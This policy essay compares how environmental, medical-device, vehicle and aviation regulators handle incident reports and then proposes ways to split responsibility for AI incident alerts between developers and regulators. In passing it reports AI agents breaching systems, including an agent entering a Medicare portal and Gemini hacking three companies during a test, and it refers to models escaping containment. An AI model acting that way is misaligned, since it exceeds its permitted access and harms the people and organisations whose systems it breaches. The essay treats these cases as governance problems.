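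*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) opens with a monitor on the roof of a Jersey City fire station. In September 2013, officials closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge in political revenge, causing enormous traffic jams. The monitor was offline for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA investigated and blamed an equipment malfunction.

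To see whether this was part of a pattern, the three economists compared the monitor's record with the city's own pollution alerts, which warn residents when the forecast is bad. The city issued 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, and on those days the monitor's sampling rate was 33% lower than usual.

They then tested 1,359 monitors in 167 counties with similar alerts. To see how large a drop could occur by chance, they repeated the test with randomly chosen dates. They found clusters of suspicious monitors in at least 14 metropolitan areas. Within a given state, a monitor was 64% more likely to look suspicious if its county was already breaking the federal limits.

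EPA officials suggested to the researchers that local staff might be taking monitors offline for maintenance, to get them ready for the coming pollution. Mu and colleagues replied that any such maintenance had made the monitors miss the peaks. Resources' *Satellites Can Supplement the Clean Air Act’s Land-Based Air Monitoring Network* warns that statistics can't reveal anyone's motive, and that many monitors have gaps because they are old and expensive to run. In 2015 more than half of the monitors for fine particles collected data on fewer than 121 days. But cost doesn't explain why monitors that are supposed to run continuously would stop more often on days with a bad forecast. Researchers have also found signs that local regulators avoid pollution hotspots when they decide where to put monitors, according to Grainger and Schreiber (2019), in *Discrimination in Ambient Air Pollution Monitoring?*

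These agencies differ somewhat from an AI regulator because they collect evidence that can be used against their own state. Still, the study suggests that some public bodies look less often when what they find would force them to act. A European authority that has seven days to act on every report of a serious incident will have a similar reason to interpret "serious incident" narrowly.

Mu and colleagues also tested a possible remedy by filling in a monitor's missing days with estimates from other monitors within 20 miles. The estimates matched real readings fairly well, explaining 81% of their variation, but there were enough nearby monitors to fill only 39% of the gaps. If the EPA counted such estimates, a state would gain much less by switching a monitor off. The EPA would in effect be treating each state as having constructive knowledge of its own pollution.

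### Whether the threat of lawsuits changes what agencies do

The states in the pollution study feared regulatory penalties, not claims for damages. Judges have often assumed that damages would make officials defensive. In *Hill v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (1988), the mother of a serial killer's last victim sued the police for failing to catch him sooner. The House of Lords rejected her claim, partly because Lord Keith thought liability might put the police in a "detrimentally defensive frame of mind". He cited no research on this. In the *Michael* case, about the mishandled emergency call, Lord Toulson was more cautious, writing that the court had no way of judging how liability would affect police operations.

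Damages can change what an agency does only if its managers notice them. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor, found in *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence* (2010) that American police officials often had little useful information about lawsuits alleging misconduct by their officers. The agency may not bear the cost either, because the money for judgments and settlements under the Federal Tort Claims Act usually comes from a central government fund rather than the careless agency's budget. An agency's leaders may therefore worry about a lawsuit mainly because of the publicity and the documents it brings out.

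Schwartz's work is about whether agencies learn from lawsuits, and the pollution study is about penalties. Neither directly tests whether a regulator that victims can sue collects less data than one with immunity. A good test would compare what similar agencies collect before and after a court or legislature changes their immunity. Until someone does this for AI regulators, the claim that liability in particular makes them avoid data is mostly an inference from how officials respond to other consequences.

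### The device reports that doctors couldn't see

Companies that sell medical devices in the United States must tell the FDA about injuries and malfunctions. After scandals over underreporting, legal changes allowed criminal penalties against companies, and the FDA began receiving thousands of reports a month, which about 15 people reviewed. Larry Kessler, then an FDA official, recalled in KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* that many reports were so similar that reading them one by one was "mind-numbing". This closely resembles the problem Takáts describes.

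Kessler's solution was to let manufacturers of certain devices stop filing individual reports on problems the FDA already knew about. Instead, they would send a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year, so that reviewers could look for new problems or sudden increases. The FDA granted 108 of these exemptions from 1997 onwards, according to its device chief, Shuren, in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*.

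The incidents in the spreadsheets did not appear individually in MAUDE, the public database that doctors and safety experts search. KFF Health News found that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the hidden files since 2016. In 2016, companies openly reported 84 injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue during operations, while the hidden files contained nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, searched MAUDE after a stapler locked up during an appendix operation, and found nothing. Robert Califf, who ran the FDA in 2016 and later had to explain the lost infant formula letters to Congress, said he had never heard of the programme.

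In June 2019, three months after the investigation appeared, the FDA cancelled the last exemptions and released 5.7 million of the hidden reports.

The FDA had received all this data, so it looks more like the agency in the blame model that keeps its data and hides it than one that refuses to receive it. The list of exempt devices was public when the programme began, but the FDA later declined to provide a full one. A request for the underlying records could take up to two years. In 2013, a researcher at Johns Hopkins criticised how few injuries the maker of a surgical robot had reported. Within months, the FDA let the company put about 1,400 injuries alleged in lawsuits into a single report.

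A good deal of evidence also supports a more innocent explanation. The reviewers were overwhelmed, and Shuren pointed out that device labels often already described the problems in the summaries. An FDA official used the stapler data for a 2004 article in a surgical journal, which would be surprising if the agency were determined to hide it. If even the commissioner didn't know about the files, nobody at the top was using them to protect the agency's reputation. Manufacturers had their own reasons to like the secrecy, because a sales representative could show a surgeon the short list of public reports and leave out the rest.

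The FDA kept using summaries after the secrecy ended, so it seems to have wanted them because of its workload. Under a newer programme, manufacturers of eligible devices can report certain malfunctions in quarterly summaries, but these go into MAUDE, where anyone can read them, and deaths and serious injuries still need individual reports. If the agency had valued summaries mainly for their secrecy, it would have had little reason to keep them once they were public. Workload doesn't explain, however, why the agency kept the summaries from doctors for so long.

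The secrecy probably affected what the FDA did with the data. It had been collecting stapler reports in the hidden files for nearly 20 years, but it didn't begin reviewing stapler safety until soon after journalists revealed the files. In 2021 it reclassified the devices to increase oversight. KFF Health News reports that researchers and patients suing manufacturers have since used the released files. An AI office that receives confidential quarterly risk summaries, as California's does, could be in much the same position for years.

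### Fewer crash reports for automated vehicles

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and the more advanced kinds of driver assistance. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) relaxed these requirements from June 2025. Companies have five days to report a fatal crash, up from one day according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). They no longer have to send a monthly report when they have no crashes to declare, or repeat what another company has already reported.

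The most relevant change is a new reporting threshold for minor crashes of automated vehicles. A company no longer has to report a crash if nobody was hurt, the damage was probably no more than $1,000, and another vehicle ran into the automated one. It must still report a crash if its own vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

NHTSA defended the changes in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It had read thousands of reports since 2021 and concluded that "fender bender" incidents were less likely to reveal anything it could act on, and that no longer collecting reports of them would let it spend more time on severe crashes. It also declined to collect reports of near misses because that would increase the burden on companies.

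The argument about staff time is plausible, but the one about the burden on companies is rather weak. NHTSA estimates that the order now takes the whole industry 19,208 hours a year, roughly the work of ten full-time employees. Companies with large robotaxi fleets could handle considerably more.

The lost reports could also have been useful. Suppose a robotaxi tends to brake for no reason, and other drivers rear-end it at low speed 30 times in a year. Each crash is trivial, but together they would reveal a fault that could kill someone on a fast road. NHTSA accepts that an automated vehicle can contribute to a crash even when it is stationary, and it relies on the more serious crashes, consumer complaints and the press to learn of problems.

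Those 30 reports would also be very embarrassing for NHTSA after a fatal crash, as the 15,214 close encounters near Washington were for the FAA. An agency that feared blame would have good reason to stop collecting such reports, and even more reason to refuse reports of near misses, which are numerous, easy to log and easy to find afterwards.

But NHTSA has also kept reports that an agency that wanted less raw data would drop. It rejected a proposal to stop collecting reports of crashes involving driver-assistance systems, because those reports had contributed to numerous investigations. It requires companies to report crashes they have only heard about and haven't verified, so they can't delay by checking the facts first. It also plans to turn its crash-reporting order into a formal regulation. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, there was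 speculation before the 2025 changes that the new administration would abolish the order, but NHTSA kept its basic structure.

The agency has also continued to use what it learns. In July 2026 it warned developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of vehicles getting in the way of police, firefighters and ambulances, as Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports. The same month, the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress for national data-sharing initiatives. But NHTSA had just withdrawn a proposed voluntary programme on the safety and transparency of automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

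The government's wish to help the industry probably explains more of this record than fear of blame does. In his letter, Duffy also asked Congress to help speed up the development of automated vehicles and lift limits on their numbers, and easing the reporting rules fits that policy well. Officials who feared blame would be unlikely to say so in a public notice, so their stated reasons can't rule out that motive, but the 2025 changes are at best weak evidence for it.

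### Authorities that asked for more

In 2026, several governments asked AI companies for more information. The AI Office followed up the companies' voluntary accounts of the summer's hacks with formal requests, and Australia and Singapore pressed for faster notice. The Straits Times reports that K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, wanted governments to be able to understand in real time what was happening.

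This is evidence against a general rule that responsibility makes authorities want to know less. It is weaker evidence against the blame model, which predicts that agencies will want information in some circumstances, including these. The hacks were already famous. If another agent had broken into a European company in November, nobody would have accepted that the AI Office was taken by surprise, so U had risen sharply and ignorance had lost most of its value.

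It also matters that Albanese and Shanmugam, who were asking for information, are politicians. They look worst when a newspaper knows about a breach before they do, and they won't have to read the notices themselves. An analyst with 300 unread messages has more to fear from another one than a minister does, so a government could sincerely demand more information while the staff who receive it privately hope for less.

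The requests were fairly narrow as well. The AI Office asked about topics it had chosen, such as whether companies run their models in environments the models can't escape, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Singapore wanted prompt notice of individual incidents. An agency can read nearly all of that, so q is high. A request for a continuous feed of unfiltered logs would have been much stronger evidence against the claim.

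Governments will soon have to decide whether they want something closer to that. GovAI recommends that AI reporting laws also cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and a company's internal use of its models. It also recommends that the laws specify what data developers must preserve. Near misses would probably be much more common than the incidents companies have to report now, and a small state office could reasonably object that it doesn't have the staff to read them all. But lack of staff would be a poor explanation for objecting to developers keeping the logs on their own servers, since nobody at the office would have to read them.

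## Ways to divide responsibility between developer and regulator

If developers keep the raw logs, a regulator does not have to read them all, but someone must still be responsible for any danger the logs would have revealed. A legislature could let victims sue the regulator, or protect it from lawsuits and supervise it in another way. It could also require most alerts to go somewhere other than the regulator first.

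### The case for letting victims sue

The argument for liability is strongest when only the authority could have warned people. In August 1986 a man climbed onto a woman's balcony in Toronto, broke in and raped her. The police had linked him to four earlier attacks on women in similar flats nearby, but had decided not to warn residents, partly because they thought women would panic and the man would flee. Only the police could have told her of the danger, and she could have protected herself if she had known. In *Jane Doe v. Metropolitan Toronto Police* (1998), an Ontario judge held the police liable and awarded her about C$220,000.

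An AI regulator will rarely be in exactly that position, because the developer usually knows about the danger too and can warn its own customers. The regulator comes closest when an employee reports something that the developer denies, or when a danger is apparent only to someone who has read reports from two developers.

In *Smith v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008), Lord Bingham, one of Britain's most senior judges, proposed that police officers who receive apparently credible evidence of a specific and imminent threat to someone's life must take reasonable steps to assess it and, if appropriate, prevent it. Stephen Smith had told the police in Brighton that a former partner was sending him death threats. By his account, officers didn't look at the messages or take a statement, and the man later attacked him with a claw hammer. The other four judges disagreed with Lord Bingham, and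 the Supreme Court rejected his proposed duty again in *Michael*. But the duty would suit an unopened AI alert well, because it would require officials to assess the threat before deciding whether to act.

Supporters also expect liability to make agencies more careful. Daryl Levinson, an American law professor, doubted this in *Making Government Pay* (2000), arguing that governments respond to votes, not money, so a damages award doesn't affect them as it would a company. The best answer is that lawsuits also give agencies information. Joanna Schwartz, who had found that many police departments ignored lawsuits against their officers, later studied a few that paid attention. In *What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (2012), she reported that the suits had alerted those departments to misconduct that their other systems had missed.

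A victim of an insolvent developer may have nobody else to sue for compensation. Special schemes like the one for LCF's investors depend on ministers' goodwill, and thousands of savers can get a minister's attention much more easily than one injured warehouse worker can.

Opponents can reply that liability compensates people rather arbitrarily. If the same fault injures one patient the day before the regulator receives an alert and another a month later, only the second has a claim against the regulator. A fund that developers paid into could compensate both, regardless of when the regulator received the alert. The United States created a similar fund for vaccine injuries in 1986 and finances it with a small tax on each dose. But such a fund would do little to make the regulator more careful.

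### The case against

Judges who oppose liability mostly worry, as Lord Keith did in the Yorkshire police case, that it would make officials defensive. A defensive AI regulator might order developers to switch off harmless systems, or forward every alert to several other agencies so that nobody could accuse it of withholding one.

The Supreme Court of Canada examined this worry in *Hill v. Hamilton-Wentworth* (2007), in which a man sued the police after spending 20 months in jail for a robbery he didn't commit. The majority held that police can be liable to suspects for careless investigations, but the man lost because the police had met the standard of the time. Chief Justice McLachlin found that the evidence did not show liability significantly changing how police behaved. Lord Bingham had argued in a 2005 case about doctors that treating awareness of a legal duty as harmful would undermine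 the whole law of professional negligence.

The Canadian dissenters argued that a duty to suspects would conflict with the police's duty to investigate crime, which is a stronger objection than the general worry that liability makes officials defensive. An AI regulator could have the same problem in reverse. If victims can sue it for leaving a model running but developers can't sue it for a needless shutdown, it will order too many shutdowns. If only developers can sue, as EU law on product warnings might allow, it will order too few.

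Lawsuits also take up staff time. Lord Keith expected police officers to spend much of theirs preparing their defence instead of suppressing crime. In an office with a dozen analysts, one large case could occupy two of them for months finding documents, delaying work on new alerts. Supporters of liability can reply that a legislative inquiry would require the same documents, but an inquiry normally follows a disaster, and claimants could sue over much smaller harms.

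The last objection is the cost to taxpayers. In *Cooper v. Hobart* (2001), an investor sued the registrar of mortgage brokers in British Columbia. She alleged that the registrar had known of serious violations by one firm in August 1996 but hadn't suspended its licence until October 1997. The Supreme Court of Canada held unanimously that the registrar owed her no duty of care. One of its reasons was that liability would in effect create an insurance scheme for investors, at great cost to taxpayers.

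Such a scheme would give a developer reason to report every fault promptly, leave the model running and then argue in court that the state should pay part of the damages. Legislators could prevent this by copying DORA's rule that the reporting firm remains fully responsible, or by letting the state recover what it pays from the developer. Neither measure would protect taxpayers if the developer had gone bankrupt, which is also when their share would be largest.

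In 2008 the Law Commission, which advises the British government on law reform, proposed a compromise under which victims could recover damages from public bodies only for "serious fault", and only where the law in question was meant to benefit people like them. Under that test, an agency would probably not be liable if a staff member misjudged a difficult report, but it might well have to pay if it left a report of a death unopened for a month. The government opposed the plan, and the commission dropped it in 2010.

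### A duty to decide and give reasons

A less drastic option is to require the agency to assess every alert, decide what to do and write down why, without requiring it to act. The EU already asks for most of this when the scientific panel sends a qualified alert. The agency would break the law by failing to decide, but not by deciding badly. The developer would remain responsible for fixing the model.

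The record could be a short note. An analyst might write that the report is credible, that the developer has disabled the agent, that no other customer uses the same version, and that someone will check the fix on 14 May. If each note took ten minutes, an agency with 2,000 alerts a month would need more than two full-time analysts just to write the notes. The agency would do better to require individual reasons for developers' incident reports and serious warnings from people, and one set of reasons for each batch of automatic flags.

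American nuclear regulation shows how a duty to act or explain can disappoint. Anyone can petition the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to take enforcement action, and its staff must either begin a proceeding or explain in writing why they won't. In 2017 the commission's inspector general reported that none of the 38 petitions filed over the previous four financial years had led to an order. The staff may have been right every time, or may have dealt with some problems informally. But officials who give reasons hundreds of times soon develop standard paragraphs, which don't show that anyone considered the particular case.

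A second reader could test for this by judging a random sample of closed alerts each quarter without seeing the first analyst's conclusion. The agency would also have to set dates for its promises and keep them, because if nobody checked, its own note about 14 May would become the best evidence against it.

### Immunity with a complaints body

A legislature could instead bar damages claims over decisions made in good faith and give victims another way to complain. Britain does this for financial regulation. People whom the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has failed can complain to an independent commissioner, who can recommend an apology or a payment, but the FCA can refuse.

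A complaints body can still help people get compensation. Equitable Life, a British insurer with more than a million policyholders, closed to new business in December 2000 because it couldn't afford promises it had made to some of them. In 2008 the Parliamentary Ombudsman found ten instances of maladministration by the public bodies that regulated it, and recommended compensation. The government resisted at first. In 2010 a new government put the policyholders' losses at about £4.3 billion and offered about £1.5 billion. Payments began in 2011, more than ten years after the closure. The policyholders would have struggled to get anything from a court, but most of them received less than a quarter of their loss.

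In AI cases, a victim can't complain about a confidential report she has never heard of, so the complaints body would need access to the agency's log and the power to start an investigation without a complaint. It would also need a few people who could tell whether an analyst's technical judgment had been reasonable.

Another problem with good-faith immunity is that it protects officials who leave alerts unopened out of carelessness, since carelessness isn't bad faith. A legislature could address this by limiting immunity to recorded decisions, including decisions about which alerts to leave until later. Officials would then have a strong reason to open each alert and record what they decided.

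### An intermediary, as in aviation

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington in bad weather hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's crews.

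The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over the reports in 1976. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) says that NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System won pilots' trust partly because NASA doesn't regulate airlines. The system has since received more than two million reports.

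If a pilot misreads an instruction and taxies across a runway in front of a landing aircraft, which stops in time, she can report it to NASA. She writes her name and telephone number on a strip at the top of the form. NASA stamps the date on the strip, and an analyst reads the report and may call her to ask, for example, what the signs looked like. NASA then removes the strip, posts it back to her and keeps no record of who she is. It also removes other details that could identify her before adding the report to a public database.

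If the FAA later learns of the incident another way, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she can use the strip to prove that she reported within ten days. As TinyFish notes, this protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes, deliberate violations or repeat offenders. NASA also leaves names in reports of accidents and crimes, and passes those reports to the authorities.

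If the analysts think that a confusing sign caused the mistake, they send an alert to the FAA or the airport. NASA can't order anyone to replace the sign, so the division of responsibility is fairly clear. NASA is answerable for spotting the hazard, and the FAA is answerable for what it does with the alert. Once alerted, the FAA can't claim that it didn't know about the sign, even though it never received the pilot's original report.

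This arrangement also reduces the incentive to avoid bad news. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that regulators may avoid asking for incident reports that could damage their reputations, and that bodies without regulatory powers are less exposed to this pressure. In the blame model, a record of a missed warning harms NASA much less than it would harm the FAA.

But an intermediary can't make the regulator act on warnings. After the 2025 collision over Washington, journalists searched NASA's database and found pilots' accounts of close calls with helicopters near the same airport, some many years old.

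Other industries have struggled to copy the system. NASA also runs a version for American railways, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some left because they thought it ineffective. They doubt it would transfer easily to AI. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, and AI staff have almost no unions to help run a scheme, as aviation unions do for some of the FAA's other programmes. Removing names from reports would also hide much less, because so few companies train the most capable models.

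TinyFish compares the aviation system with SAFE, an alliance for disclosing AI incidents, and finds that SAFE's reports go to the alliance itself rather than to an independent recipient. SAFE lists removing identities as a principle but hasn't yet put it into practice. It also has no formal protection for companies that disclose incidents.

An AI intermediary would probably work best for employees' accounts of near misses, where learning what went wrong matters more than identifying who was at fault. It would be a poor place to report a model that is currently giving patients the wrong doses, because someone has to know which model and which hospitals are involved. Those alerts need a faster route, such as one modelled on the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies at a single contact point and forwards each to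 the agencies responsible. A similar centre could have sent OpenAI's Medicare email to the security analysts and the AI Safety Institute on the same morning.

### Logs that stay outside the agency

The regulator could also leave the raw data with the developer, receive regular summaries, and have a legal right to inspect the rest. American airlines have a similar arrangement for flight data. Under a voluntary programme, they analyse recordings from routine flights and give the FAA aggregate trends. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds data from many airlines and runs studies across all of them.

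The developer could be required to keep its logs for a fixed period, watch them for trouble and send the agency accurate summaries. The agency would have to read the summaries and follow up anything odd. This division is practical for AI because no agency wants to store the 50 petabytes that OpenAI searched in the review that uncovered the Medicare breach.

How long a company keeps its logs can determine whether it finds a breach. OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal in June, and the company's security team had written up the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, it might never have found the breach. Companies may also have a reason to delete logs early. Wei and Heim cite work showing that firms may deliberately keep fewer records if they expect those records to be used in court.

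A developer could also alter its logs. To make changes detectable, it could send the agency a daily cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the whole log file. Changing even one character would produce a different code, so an inspector could later check that the logs were the originals. The hash wouldn't show whether the developer had recorded everything.

Spot checks would help with careless or dishonest summaries, but they would usually miss rare omissions. If a summary omits something important from one test run in 20, an inspector who examines 60 runs at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one omission. If the omission affects one run in 10,000, the chance is about 0.6%. The incidents that matter most may well be that rare, so the agency would also need to search the logs for particular behaviour.

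An independent custodian would be harder to pressure than the developer's own staff. But someone would have to pay it, and an archive of logs from every leading AI company would be a major target for spies.

The agency couldn't escape blame simply by not looking at the logs. After a disaster, a lawyer would ask why it had never used its right of access, and if the summaries had contained a clue, a court might hold that it ought to have looked. If the summaries had been misleading, the agency would have a good answer, and most of the blame should fall on the developer.

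### A public register

A register would list each alert and its outcome. Independent Australia has published a proposal for a register of AI near misses, such as a benefits system that wrongly flags hundreds of applications before staff intervene. Private databases of AI incidents already exist, but Wei and Heim find that they often lack the detail needed to learn from an incident, and that industry and government take little part in them.

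An official register could be more useful, even with very little detail. An entry for the Medicare email might have shown that Services Australia received an alert on 10 September, opened it on 11 September, and confirmed the vulnerability and closed the portal on 15 September. The public did not learn those dates until November. The register would make the agency answerable for delay and the developer answerable for any fix still marked unfinished.

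A description of how an agent escaped could help someone make another agent escape, so the agency might publish the dates at once and the explanation after the fix. Companies will also dispute the accuracy of what is published. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission has run a public database of product complaints since 2011, and it lets manufacturers respond before it publishes a complaint. One company sued anyway to stop a report linking its product to a baby's death, and in 2012 a judge blocked publication, ruling that the report was misleading.

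A register could also change what officials count as an alert. If the public can see how much time has passed since each entry, a worried official may treat a phone call as an informal conversation and never log it. To discourage this, the law could let senders add their own entry if the agency hasn't done so within a week, though the agency would then have to remove hoaxes.

### What current AI proposals ask of each side

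GovAI's September 2026 brief makes seven recommendations, most of which concern developers. Three are about reporting near misses, reporting incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and preserving data. The other four are these:

- Independent investigators should examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
- It should be easier to tell whose agent was responsible for an incident.
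- Governments should pilot safe harbours, meaning legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.
- Developers should plan how to fix failures, and somebody should check that they have done it and share the lessons across the industry.

The recommendation on training, evaluation and internal use would cover incidents like one Fischer and Presta describe, in which Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test. Google told the public nearly two months later, after a newspaper asked about it.

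Of the seven recommendations, only those on investigation and follow-up clearly give the authority work to do after a report arrives, and it could delegate the investigations. None sets a deadline for the authority to read a report or reply to it. But following up on a fix is a substantial duty, because the authority must first understand the failure. Follow-up would also leave a record of any promise the developer broke.

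Australia's plans place even more responsibility on the developer. Under the coming law, companies would have to manage serious risks, maintain security, allow independent evaluation and disclose incidents rapidly, according to iTnews. The plan sets out less for the government to do. The rapid review recommended clearer escalation rules, and EconoTimes reports that the AI Safety Institute will consider what capacity it needs for research and evaluation. The Australian Computer Society reports that its head asked where the people qualified to do this work were in the plan.

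Companies that report on time can expect some protection from penalties, HeadTopics reports, but the government hasn't said how much or what "on time" will mean. OpenAI might not have qualified, since it waited at least 29 days after writing up the Medicare breach. Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) offers a possible model. It requires companies to report ransomware payments but limits what officials can do with the reports and when anyone can use them as evidence against the company. Similar limits would protect a developer's report without excusing the conduct it describes, so a developer could tell the government everything it knew and still have to pay its victims.

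Some experts would be wary of going further. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) favours liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour. It also criticises a framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would have to evaluate models before release, but developers could release them anyway if it missed its deadline. A missed deadline would in practice amount to permission, as it does when British banks are waiting for consent to a payment.

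An Australian parliamentary committee wants the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This could cut the delay before an alert reaches officials from weeks to minutes. It would also raise the question of whether the government is treated as knowing what the expert knows. If an expert sees a model escape on Monday and tells the government on Thursday, a claimant will argue that the government received the alert on Monday. The expert's independence might help the government counter that argument, especially if the expert doesn't work for the regulator.

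A few older proposals give the authorities more to do. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants reporting to help the government coordinate its response to major incidents and investigate their causes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* combines safe harbours for developers with funding for the government to analyse and respond to reports. Without that funding, an agency could have a legal duty to review every report but lack the staff to do it.
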